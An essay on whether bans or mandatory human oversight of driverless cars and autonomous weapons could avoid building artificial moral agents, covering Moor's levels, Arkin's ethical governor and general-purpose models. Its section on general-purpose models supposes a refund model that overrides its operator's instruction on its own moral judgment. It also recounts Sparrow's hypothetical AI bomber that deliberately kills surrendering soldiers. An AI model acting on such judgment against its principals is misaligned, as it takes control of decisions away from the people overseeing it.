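# Banning Autonomous Vehicles and Weapons, or Requiring Human Oversight, to Avoid Artificial Moral Agents

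## The proposal and the terms it uses

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Much of their literature concerns machines such as driverless cars and armed robots, whose mistakes can kill, often before any person could step in. Many writers in the field conclude that these machines will need some moral judgment of their own. Lawmakers could instead ban these machines from roads and armies, or require a human to make or supervise their decisions. If they can do that, nobody has to build a moral machine, at least for driving and war.

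The field's own early literature mentions this alternative as a fallback. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, argued that engineers would have to build artificial moral agents (AMAs) into new technologies, and called the task "necessary and inevitable". A page later, they added that if there are "clear limits in our ability to develop or manage AMAs", people will have to turn away from a "false reliance on autonomous systems" and towards more human intervention in the decisions of computers and robots.

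The condition covers managing AMAs as well as building them, so a moral machine that worked in the laboratory would presumably meet it too if nobody could adequately test or correct the machine in use. Still, the three authors kept human intervention only as a fallback in case AMAs disappoint. Anyone who proposes to avoid AMAs altogether reverses that order and would restrict the machines first, whether or not engineers could make them moral.

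Two of the three later softened their position, to different degrees. Allen and Wallach wrote in a later chapter that AMAs are inevitable only "in a weak sense", a phrase quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). In his newspaper essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen allowed that prohibition might succeed for robot weapons but doubted that it could keep autonomous robots out of homes, elder care and public spaces. Wallach went further and advocated keeping humans in charge of weapons. In February 2012 he drafted a proposal for a US presidential order declaring that weapons able to start lethal attacks by themselves violate the laws of armed conflict, as he recounts in *Killer robots are coming next* (2015), a book excerpt published in Salon. Allen's forecast was a guess about politics, but it gives a good reason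 to study cars and weapons together, since the same strategy may work for one and fail for the other.

### The argument in steps

The case for avoidance has four steps, and a different body of evidence bears on each.

1. A machine needs moral judgment of its own only if it decides alone in a situation with moral stakes. It is an open question whether a machine needs such judgment even then, since careful safety engineering might do instead, or a moral choice that lawmakers have settled in advance.
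2. The law can keep machines out of such situations. The record of treaty talks on autonomous weapons, and of statutes on driverless vehicles, shows how far this is true.
3. Where the law does let a machine in, it can keep a human deciding. That holds only if people who oversee automated systems notice errors and act in time, which is a matter for experiments and accident reports.
4. So society can avoid AMAs in vehicles and weapons. Whether it should depends on how many lives the restrictions save or cost, and whether it will go on doing so depends on how the public and regulators react as they gain experience.

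Machine ethicists themselves supply most of the support for step 1. Wallach, in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, wrote that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response, but that a robot likely to meet circumstances its designers could not foresee needs some way to evaluate courses of action explicitly. Allen (2010) drew the same distinction in an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*. In a closed setting with few options, the designers make the moral choices beforehand, which he and Wallach call operational morality. In an open setting, the machine has to detect the morally relevant features itself and choose accordingly, which they call functional morality. A law that narrows the setting therefore reduces how much moral judgment the machine could need, even if no human oversees the machine.

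Step 3 is less precise than it seems, because deciding and supervising are different tasks. A supervised machine still acts on its own until someone intervenes, so supervision supports the argument only when someone can intervene before the harm occurs.

### Which machines count as moral agents

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that makes moral judgments and acts on them without real-time human input. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that its moral reasoning must go beyond safety and security. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, also require it to adapt its judgments to complex and novel situations. Nobody in this debate requires it to be conscious or have free will. Allen and colleagues set those questions aside and asked only how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents.

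Avoiding AMAs is easier than it first sounds because the absence of a human is part of the definition. A drone that ranked possible targets by how acceptable it would be to strike them, then waited for an officer's decision, would contain moral reasoning but would not be an AMA. Delphi, a 2021 program from the Allen Institute for AI that returned moral verdicts on situations users typed in, also falls outside the definition because it gave its verdicts to a reader and did not act on them. In the Carnegie Council conversation *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Wallach said that nobody before Delphi had made a serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgments. Allen described how badly it could go wrong, condemning mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children and accepting genocide if it saved a certain number of people. Later language models handle such questions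 far better.

The usual way to sort machines by moral capacity comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, described four kinds of ethical agent, which Formosa and Ryan number as levels:

- **Level 1, the ethical impact agent,** has effects that matter morally, whatever its makers had in mind. A kettle that can burn a hand is one.
- **Level 2, the implicit ethical agent,** has a safe or honest response built into it but no representation of any moral principle. A cash machine pays out the right sum because of its programming. It does not weigh the value of honesty.
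- **Level 3, the explicit ethical agent,** represents moral rules or values and uses them to work out what to do. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its software aims to maximise total happiness.
- **Level 4, the full ethical agent,** has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Moor's example is a normal adult human being.

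The dispute over AMAs concerns Level 3. Safe kettles and accurate cash machines are uncontroversial, and Formosa and Ryan largely set Level 4 aside because conscious machines do not seem imminent. But they think engineers could probably already build a crude version of their pedestrian-counting car. Moor thought Level 4 was too high an aim for the time being and Level 2 too low. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would stop at safe machines and call them safe. In these terms, a supporter of avoidance wants vehicles and weapons to stay at Level 2, with humans supplying any missing judgment.

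Formosa and Ryan concede that the border between Levels 2 and 3 is unclear in marginal cases, which makes it difficult for lawmakers to use. Suppose a car's software treats hitting a pedestrian as much worse than denting a bumper. Two inspectors could read the same code and disagree about whether it is ordinary safety engineering or a judgment about the value of life. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a rule aimed at the reasoning itself, a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim they have ethical reasoning skills. A manufacturer could presumably escape it by dropping the claim. Regulators can more easily check whether a person is present and what that person can do, and for that they need terms for the human's role.

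### The human's place in the decision

Three phrases describe where the human stands. They come from military usage, but they fit vehicles too.

With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take the critical action until a person approves it. The United States operated remotely piloted drones this way over Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to Wallach, officers far from the battlefield decided whether a legitimate target was in sight and then authorised the missile. Some driver-assistance systems also propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it.

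With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Google's experimental cars of 2011 worked this way. Allen reported the company's estimate that a human co-pilot had to intervene about once every 1,000 miles. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, also works this way when its crew has set it to fire automatically and stands ready to halt it. Wallach points out that such systems can intercept a missile well before anyone has time to decide, so the crew's power to intervene may be of little use in any single engagement.

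With a *human out of the loop*, nobody approves or watches the individual action. A landmine explodes without anyone deciding to harm the person who steps on it. An empty robotaxi brakes for a cyclist on its own, even if remote staff can advise it when it gets stuck. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It can have a human on the loop or out of it.

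Allen noted in 2011 that military speakers had begun to replace "man in the loop" with "man on the loop". They changed the term because drones and ground robots had to adjust to local conditions faster than a distant operator could receive a signal and respond.

For road vehicles there is a finer scale. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, divides driving automation into six levels according to who does what:

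| SAE level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or brake in an emergency | A car with a blind-spot alarm |
| 1 | The car controls either steering or speed; the human does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car controls both; the human must watch the road throughout | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | The car drives under set conditions; the human may look away but must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022 |
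| 4 | The car drives under set conditions and needs nobody to take over | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a human driver could | None on sale |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is still the driver, even if they barely use the controls. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system*, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Level 3 is hard to classify in loop terms because the person is out of the loop until the car signals them to take over, and then they must be back in control within seconds.

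Weapons have no equally established scale, but two of the levels have rough counterparts. A Phalanx closely watched by its crew resembles a Level 2 car. South Korea has deployed a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone since 2010, which Wallach describes as able to shoot anything that moves there. If that is right, the robot is closer to Level 4, because it works without help but only within one strip of land.

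### Four legal instruments

Lawmakers who want to avoid AMAs can choose among four instruments, and they often combine them.

*Prohibition* means banning the machine, or banning it from acting without a human. Either ban needs a definition that both sides can apply. IEEE Spectrum's *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons* argues that if states cannot agree where semi-autonomous weapons end and autonomous ones begin, they will not be able to avoid crossing the line even if they want to. Wallach, who favours a ban, admits the difficulty in Communications of the ACM's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, writing that lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon, perhaps with just a switch or a few lines of code.

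*Limits on place or use* let the machine operate only where it is unlikely to face a hard choice. Societies already treat many dangerous tools this way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that people do not normally use chainsaws in daycare centres, and that nobody minds the unpredictability of AlphaGo, Google's Go program, because it can only play Go. Wallach's proposed weapons ban makes exceptions of this sort. He would accept defensive systems that shoot at incoming unmanned missiles, and thinks states might also exempt weapons that attack only unmanned submarines.

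*Mandatory human approval* puts a person in the loop by law. Wallach gives the example of a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost by satellite navigation. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians, so the facts on which the commander approved the attack no longer hold. Wallach therefore wants designated personnel to authorise each attack in real time, and considers neither an advance order nor supervision "on the loop" sufficient. Nearly all the states at the 2016 Geneva talks had adopted the phrase *meaningful human control*, the standard that human involvement must be informed and effective and not merely formal. Their definitions ranged from requiring only an order before launch to requiring a person to take part in selecting and killing each target.

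*Mandatory human supervision* puts a person on the loop. For cars, this usually means a *human monitor*, a licensed person who must by law sit in the vehicle, ready to take over.

Applied to a robotaxi and an armed drone, the four would work roughly as follows.

| Instrument | Robotaxi | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No car may carry passengers without a human driver | No drone may select and attack targets by itself |
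| Limits on place or use | The car may run only on approved streets, or below a set speed | The drone may attack by itself only at sea, or only against unmanned targets |
| Mandatory human approval | The car stops and waits for a person's consent before an unusual manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle | The drone finds a target, and an officer authorises each strike |
| Mandatory human supervision | A human monitor sits at the controls and can brake or steer | The drone attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off |

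For the drone, a ban and a requirement for human approval have nearly the same effect. If an officer must authorise every strike, the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon, so an army can obey the ban and keep flying armed drones. Wallach treats the ban and the approval requirement as one demand. This compromise doesn't work for the robotaxi, which makes critical decisions in fractions of a second, all day long, so no person could approve each one. Approval can cover only the rare moments when the car is able to stop and wait. A legislature that wants human control over every driving decision has to require a driver, or else settle for a person to monitor the car and rely on that person's attention.

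## Do machines in morally serious situations need moral reasoning?

Lawmakers would not need any of these instruments to avoid AMAs if cars and weapons could do their work without moral judgment. Many machines already do vital work that way. A patient in intensive care may die if a heart monitor fails, but nobody expects the monitor to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use examples like this to argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but they do not try to teach it ethics.

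The distinction is a response to the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who wrote that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral dilemma for a robot, because whatever it does may harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that, on this view, factory robots would need moral reasoning too. So would phones, fridges and kettles, if harm includes misuse of the personal data that connected devices collect.

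They then pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks AMAs are inevitable. Even if robots are bound to enter hospitals and armies, people will either give them a moral role or withhold it. If people give them one, machine ethicists still have to show that this step was inevitable, since plenty of machines do useful work in such places without a moral role. Robots without one are in the same position as the hospital's microwaves and coffee machines, which people can build without machine ethics.

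Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator who sees its estimate decides what to do and is responsible for that decision.

The dilemma defeats the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable, and some machine ethicists accept this. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight contributors. The roboticist Alan Winfield, one of the eight, agrees outright that machines with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable.

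Corti is a weaker example than it looks because, as the philosopher Fabio Fossa points out, it only supports a person who does the job. The fair comparison would be an automatic emergency service that took the call and sent the ambulance by itself. Fossa argues that if a human needs moral agency to do a task, handing the whole task to a machine also hands over a moral role. He thinks driving is arguably such a task.

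That test probably asks too much. Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, imagines a Corti reliable enough to send ambulances on its own, and argues that it still would not need moral reasoning. Its programmers believe in helping people who are having heart attacks, so they write a rule that sends an ambulance when the signs appear. The program only has to get the facts right, much as a cash machine only has to count correctly. It is harder when two callers need the same ambulance, but a health service could still set the order of priority beforehand. A machine that takes over a morally serious job also takes over the moral decisions in it, so its need for moral reasoning depends on how many of those decisions people can settle in advance.

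### Who answers for the machine

An older case against AMAs rests on responsibility. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, wanted designers to keep responsibility for computer systems "tethered to humans". *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* summarises rules on the subject written by a group that Miller led. Under these rules, the people who design, develop and deploy a computer system share responsibility for it, and they can do this work responsibly only if they consider the people and institutions around the system.

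The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argued more provocatively, in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, and so remain responsible for what the robots do. By slaves she meant "servants you own", and she thought it would be wrong to build robots to which people owed the duties they owe to persons. The title caused trouble, and in *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, and that the phrase would make it obvious that robots are not human.

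Her practical worry is that organisations will use machines to escape blame. She compares blaming a military robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees, instead of the chain of command that created the conditions there. In her more ordinary example, a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary but lowered its standard of service from what a reasonable person could do to what a ticket machine can do.

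These arguments identify who should answer for a machine, but not how much it may do alone. Bryson asks for machines "operated correctly within the limits we set for them". A car maker could set those limits at the factory and accept liability for every crash, with nobody watching the car. On Fossa's similar reading, Johnson and Bryson reject machines as fully responsible moral agents, which leaves room for tools that follow moral constraints. Human responsibility is therefore easier to secure than human control, so a supporter of avoidance who wants a person in or on the loop needs a further argument.

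Formosa and Ryan think the law can also deal with the *responsibility gap*, which arises when no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the decision. Legislators could make manufacturers or owners legally responsible, or require all users of driverless cars to pay into an insurance scheme. Dog owners are already responsible for what their dogs do, even though they don't control every move. Formosa and Ryan concede that victims may still want to see a particular person punished, which insurance cannot provide. That is a bigger problem for weapons than for cars, because most crash victims mainly need compensation, whereas the law on war crimes exists largely to punish individuals.

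### Where safety design runs out

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would prevent harm with ordinary safety measures. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and cookers have lights that warn of a hot surface. When such features are not enough, people restrict where they use the device. They argue that machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should talk about safety, because calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

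Formosa and Ryan agree about toasters but describe three kinds of case in which a safe machine falls short:

- **Harm through inaction.** A safe robot will not knock anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- **Conflicts between people.** A robotic triage nurse may not have enough medicine for all its patients, and a car may be unable to avoid hitting someone.
- **Conflicts between safety and other values.** A robot that cares only about safety might press a patient to take medicine that the patient has every right to refuse.

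Formosa and Ryan add the condition that handing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. This excludes more cases than it may seem to. For example, if someone refuses a pill, the decision about what to do can usually wait for a nurse. Formosa and Ryan also mention weapons designed to kill as a case where people may want to keep a human in the loop, so their defence of AMAs does not commit them to Ronald Arkin's proposal for an ethical autonomous weapon.

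Some machine ethicists would restrict machines further. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical software for care robots, recommend human control wherever people disagree about the right action. They would not let a machine work autonomously in a field unless there was consensus on what it should do in the situations it might face there. Applied strictly, this rule would keep driverless cars off the road until people agreed on what the cars should do in unavoidable crashes. It would also limit moral machines to easier moral problems, which designers have the best chance of settling in advance.

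Restricting the setting is difficult in practice for cars. Robbins later developed the idea under the name *envelopment*. A dishwasher works inside a box, so its makers need not worry that it will hit someone. The equivalent for cars would be zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and with road signs that machines can read in any weather. Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave human drivers, who are more dangerous, on the roads everywhere else. They add that dilemmas could still arise inside a zone if a car broke down in front of another or an animal got through the fence. The second objection is weaker, since a zone that prevents most dilemmas is useful even if a few still occur. The first could defeat the scheme if driverless cars are much safer than human drivers on ordinary roads.

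### Braking or swerving

A hypothetical crash shows the limits of each argument. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, then brakes hard, slowing the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs almost 15 metres to stop, so if it brakes in its lane, it will hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. It could also swerve into the next lane, where a cyclist is riding.

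Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's remedies work well in some cases but not all. At 30 km/h the same car would stop within about 6 metres, and nobody would have to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist. A lower speed limit does more good here than moral reasoning could. But if a child runs out 3 metres ahead, even the slower car cannot stop in time. Formosa and Ryan accept that safer cars will face fewer of these cases but insist that some will remain. They argue that when one occurs, something has to determine whose safety comes first, and no human can do it in time.

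Autonomous cars can face morally serious situations, but it does not follow that the car must do the moral reasoning. Engineers could program it to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane. The car would then follow a fixed rule without comparing people, which would make it an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. Rosas recommends roughly this for crash dilemmas. He thinks the law should constrain the programming and that the car should reason only about the facts.

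Under the fixed rule, the car will hit the pedestrian even when the next lane is empty and it could have steered clear. So the engineers might write a better rule, under which the car brakes and steers only into empty space. That seems to avoid ranking harms, because the swerve helps the pedestrian and hurts nobody.

The trouble is that the car never knows for certain that the space is empty. It has an estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the swerve hits a cyclist hidden behind a van, *K* the harm of hitting the cyclist and *H* the harm of hitting the pedestrian. Leaving aside any risk to the passenger, a car that minimises expected harm should swerve whenever

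*p* × *K* < *H*

If the two collisions are equally bad, the car should swerve unless a cyclist is certain to be there. Few engineers would accept that. If they allow a swerve only when *p*, the probability that a cyclist is there, is below 2%, they are treating a collision with the cyclist as 50 times as bad as one with the pedestrian. They may have good reasons, for example that it is worse to steer at someone who was safe than to fail to avoid someone who stepped into the road. A ban on swerving sets the limit at zero, which gives the cyclist absolute priority.

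So nobody can fully specify "safe" here without ranking harms, at least implicitly. But people can do the ranking months before the crash, and lawmakers can do it for every manufacturer by writing rules for unavoidable crashes. The car then only has to estimate *p* and compare it with a preset number.

The crash also shows how small the difference between Moor's Levels 2 and 3 can be. One car might store the figure of 2%, while another might calculate it from stored values of 50 for harm to the cyclist and 1 for harm to the pedestrian. The two would behave identically in this crash, yet Formosa and Ryan's test seems to count only the second as a moral agent, because only the second represents the value of the people involved. Their behavior could differ if there were three pedestrians in the road. The second car could add up the harms and allow a higher risk to the cyclist, while the first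 would still use 2%.

That flexibility is the best argument for the second car. Formosa and Ryan add that a human driver in such a crash acts on instinct, whereas a computer has time to weigh moral considerations. But the people who write a fixed rule have far more time than either. The rule's main weakness is in situations they failed to foresee, and this example doesn't show how common those are.

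Explicit moral rules also bring a security risk. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of its code. Attackers can tamper with ordinary safety software too, but he considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because an attacker can reverse their whole purpose by changing the code in one place.

### The case for and against a moratorium

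Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want their moratorium on sales to give academics time to study the issues while protecting users. They also think they have shifted the burden of proof, so that machine ethicists must now give better reasons for building such robots. Similarly, Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, sees no significant direct threat in scientific work on AMAs but opposes their early practical and commercial use. He worries, among other things, that a market in copies of individual people's moral views would disadvantage those who could not afford a copy, and that people would come to use a narrower range of ethical arguments.

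In 2019, Winfield called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop AMAs commercially. The few laboratory prototypes had very limited abilities. If AMAs ever became practical, he wanted public consultation, followed by stricter regulation than for ordinary robots.

The burden of proof is also open to dispute. A lack of good reasons to build something does not usually justify banning its sale. Someone who wants to stop willing buyers and sellers normally has to show that the product does harm and that a milder rule would not work. If the danger is that buyers will mistake a safe robot for a caring one, the law could forbid misleading advertising instead.

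One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples fits badly with a moratorium. A woman has been drinking with her partner, who becomes violent. She runs to her car, but it detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it would be to program the right answer. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol lock, which responds only to the reading, would leave her stranded every time. The example therefore counts against simple machines at least as much as against moral ones, and hardly anyone would ban alcohol locks because of it.

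A moratorium on sales would also fail to cover many autonomous weapons, because a state can build them in its own laboratories for its own army without selling them to anyone. Rules on how armies use weapons would apply whether or not the weapons had been sold.

### General-purpose models

Autonomous cars and weapons are built for fairly narrow tasks, but general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and software agents, can receive almost any request. Some developers train these models on written ethical principles. Anthropic, for example, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

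Whether such a model is an AMA depends partly on how people use it. For example, a shop might let a model answer complaints and pay refunds by itself, but instruct it to deny refunds that customers are legally entitled to. If the model judges that this would be dishonest and pays a customer anyway, it has made a moral judgment and acted on it without real-time human input, so it meets the definition of an AMA. It would not meet the definition if an employee had to approve each decision.

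Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define AMAs as robots, which doesn't necessarily exclude software. In 2010, Bryson already counted a digital assistant that listens and talks to people as a robot, and Formosa and Ryan include programs without bodies among AMAs. Formosa and Ryan also write that a neural network trained on ethical data could be an explicit ethical agent if it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. They expected simple agents for single fields to come before general-purpose ones.

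One serious reason to doubt that the refund model is an explicit ethical agent is that nobody can simply look up a moral principle inside it. An explicit ethical agent is supposed to represent moral principles and act on them, but training on a written text changes a very large set of numbers in the model. The model can quote a principle when asked for its reasons, but the quotation may not reflect what produced the decision. Anyone who insists on a visible representation can therefore deny that the model is an explicit ethical agent. The model does seem to pass Formosa and Ryan's looser test, which requires adapting moral judgments to new situations.

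The second doubt concerns moral agency itself. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) distinguishes the standard approach, which looks for the features that make humans moral agents, from the functionalist approach, which asks whether a machine can perform the functions of one. Recent work on the standard side holds that current systems do not qualify as moral agents. According to *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), moral agency requires intentional action, an understanding of norms, and accountability. The paper argues that AI systems have only the agency people delegate to them, and that responsibility stays with the people who design them and delegate to them. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* (2026) also denies that present AI systems are moral agents and notes that they lack sentience and a human sense of responsibility.

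Both could be right about blame and the refund model would still be classified the same way, because the definition of an AMA requires neither sentience nor responsibility. Functional definitions can be too broad, though. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require a moral agent to be interactive, autonomous, adaptive and capable of causing moral good or evil. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) concluded that intelligent software agents already met these criteria, years before the current models. Requiring the system to make a moral judgment excludes many of those programs but not the refund model.

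Researchers have been slow to test particular models against these definitions. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that one openly favoured developing artificial moral agents (AMAs), two opposed it and seven were neutral. They suggest that the need for AMAs seems imminent as AI spreads into services such as web search, but also that policy could keep humans overseeing morally sensitive decisions. They deliberately concentrated on conceptual and ethical work and gave little attention to technical systems, so their review does not settle whether any existing model qualifies as an AMA.

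The argument that some machines need moral reasoning is stronger for general-purpose models than for cars. The philosopher Erica Neely wrote in 2019 that a general system would end up in many kinds of situations, some of them morally serious, and that a human could not practically intervene in each. Rosas thought fixed rules could be enough for cars, but he expected machines able to learn about any subject to need moral reasoning. He thought the only way to avoid this would be to prevent such machines from acting, which might be neither feasible nor safe.

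If these models count as AMAs, Winfield's objection that nobody had begun to develop AMAs commercially is out of date, and rules for cars and weapons will prevent only some AMAs. The rules could even fail to cover some AMAs in cars. A passenger in labour might ask a robotaxi to run a red light on an empty street. If a general-purpose model weighs the request and controls the driving, the car contains an AMA, even if engineers fixed its emergency braking rule years earlier. To prevent this, a legislature would have to stop the model from giving driving commands, or require it to pass the request to a person.

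## Banning autonomous weapons or building ethical ones

The choice between banning a machine and giving it moral judgment is clearest with weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed autonomous weapons that would obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. His opponents want a treaty that leaves the decision to kill with people. Both sides want fewer war crimes and civilian deaths. Arkin's weapon would be an artificial moral agent (AMA) because it would apply legal and moral rules to each possible target, then fire or hold fire without human approval.

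### How the ethical governor works

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine within safe limits, and Arkin borrowed the name. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the *ethical governor* as a bolt-on component between the software that controls a robot and the hardware that carries out its commands. The control software proposes a strike, and the governor lets it through, alters it or blocks it. The check runs only while humans have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It goes as follows:

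1. The governor turns sensor data and intelligence into logical statements, for example that the target is inside a designated kill zone or that a hospital is nearby. If the robot is not certain enough what the target is, it may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. They come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a force when it may fight on a particular mission. A single violation blocks the strike.
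3. It then looks for an obligation. A lawful target is not enough, because at least one rule of engagement must actually require the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.
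5. When the governor blocks a strike, it reports the rule responsible to the operator and to the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The control software ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

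It did so because the prototype contained a table of how much civilian harm each level of military importance could justify. For targets of the highest importance, the table allowed any amount. The figures were hypothetical, but a real weapon would need a similar table, and someone would have to fill it in. People would make the hardest trade-off in advance and the machine would look it up, as with a car's preset rule for swerving.

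According to Communications of the ACM, an operator can always overrule the governor to stop the robot from shooting, but overruling it to make the robot fire requires two people's signatures, and military lawyers then receive a report.

Arkin's group later added an *ethical adaptor*, which tightens the constraints after something goes wrong. After each strike, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. If the damage is clearly worse, the robot raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, although they say the robot does not feel anything. The number cannot come down during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it cannot use any weapons until a review after the mission, but it can still do reconnaissance.

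In their example, a drone drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds 1 point for each death, 50 for exceeding the permitted level of civilian deaths and 25 for exceeding the permitted damage to buildings. It then multiplies the total by 0.75, because the mission is of medium importance:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

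The maximum is 100, so another mistake of the same size would disarm the drone. The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works. On a more important mission the multiplier is lower, so a robot that made the same mistake would keep its weapons for longer. The adaptor also responds only after a bad strike, so it cannot prevent a first massacre, though it can prevent a second.

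### The comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin asks only that robots behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers have set a low standard. His main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

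Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, even if the enemy then destroys it. It does not get angry or frightened, and the survey linked anger to mistreatment. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from many sources more quickly. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

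The survey is good evidence about soldiers but provides no evidence about robots. Much of the abuse it records, such as kicking a civilian or wrecking a house, happens during work that an armed drone would not take over. The argument about self-protection is stronger, but it doesn't depend on the weapon being autonomous. As the philosopher Peter Asaro pointed out in 2012, a remote operator is already out of danger and so escapes many of the pressures that lead soldiers to make mistakes.

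The US Army funded Arkin's work on the governor with a three-year grant of $300,000. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers usually get little or no feedback on whether the military will use what they deliver. His group tested the governor only in simulation, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the test scenarios supplied the relevant information about the target at the start. The funeral test therefore showed that the software would block a strike once it was told the target was in a cemetery, but not that a drone could recognise a funeral or tell a fighter from a mourner. Arkin and colleagues concede that the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately enough in most situations.

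Better cameras and image recognition solve only part of this problem. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the robot must classify a situation correctly before any coded rule can help, which is very hard when fighters wear no uniform. Judging proportionality is harder still, because it means weighing expected civilian harm against expected military gain. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no ethical governor that could make that judgment.

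*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring its conduct. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it does better. Letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra care to spare civilians. The worked example is again the convoy, the hospital and the taxi. The project includes engineers from the arms maker Lockheed Martin and is funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper describes a method and gives no scores for any actual weapon, so Arkin's central claim, that such a weapon would behave better than soldiers, still hasn't been tested directly.

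### Who answers for a robot's war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known philosophical argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. The AI does this deliberately and for reasons, not because of a malfunction. Perhaps it judged that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

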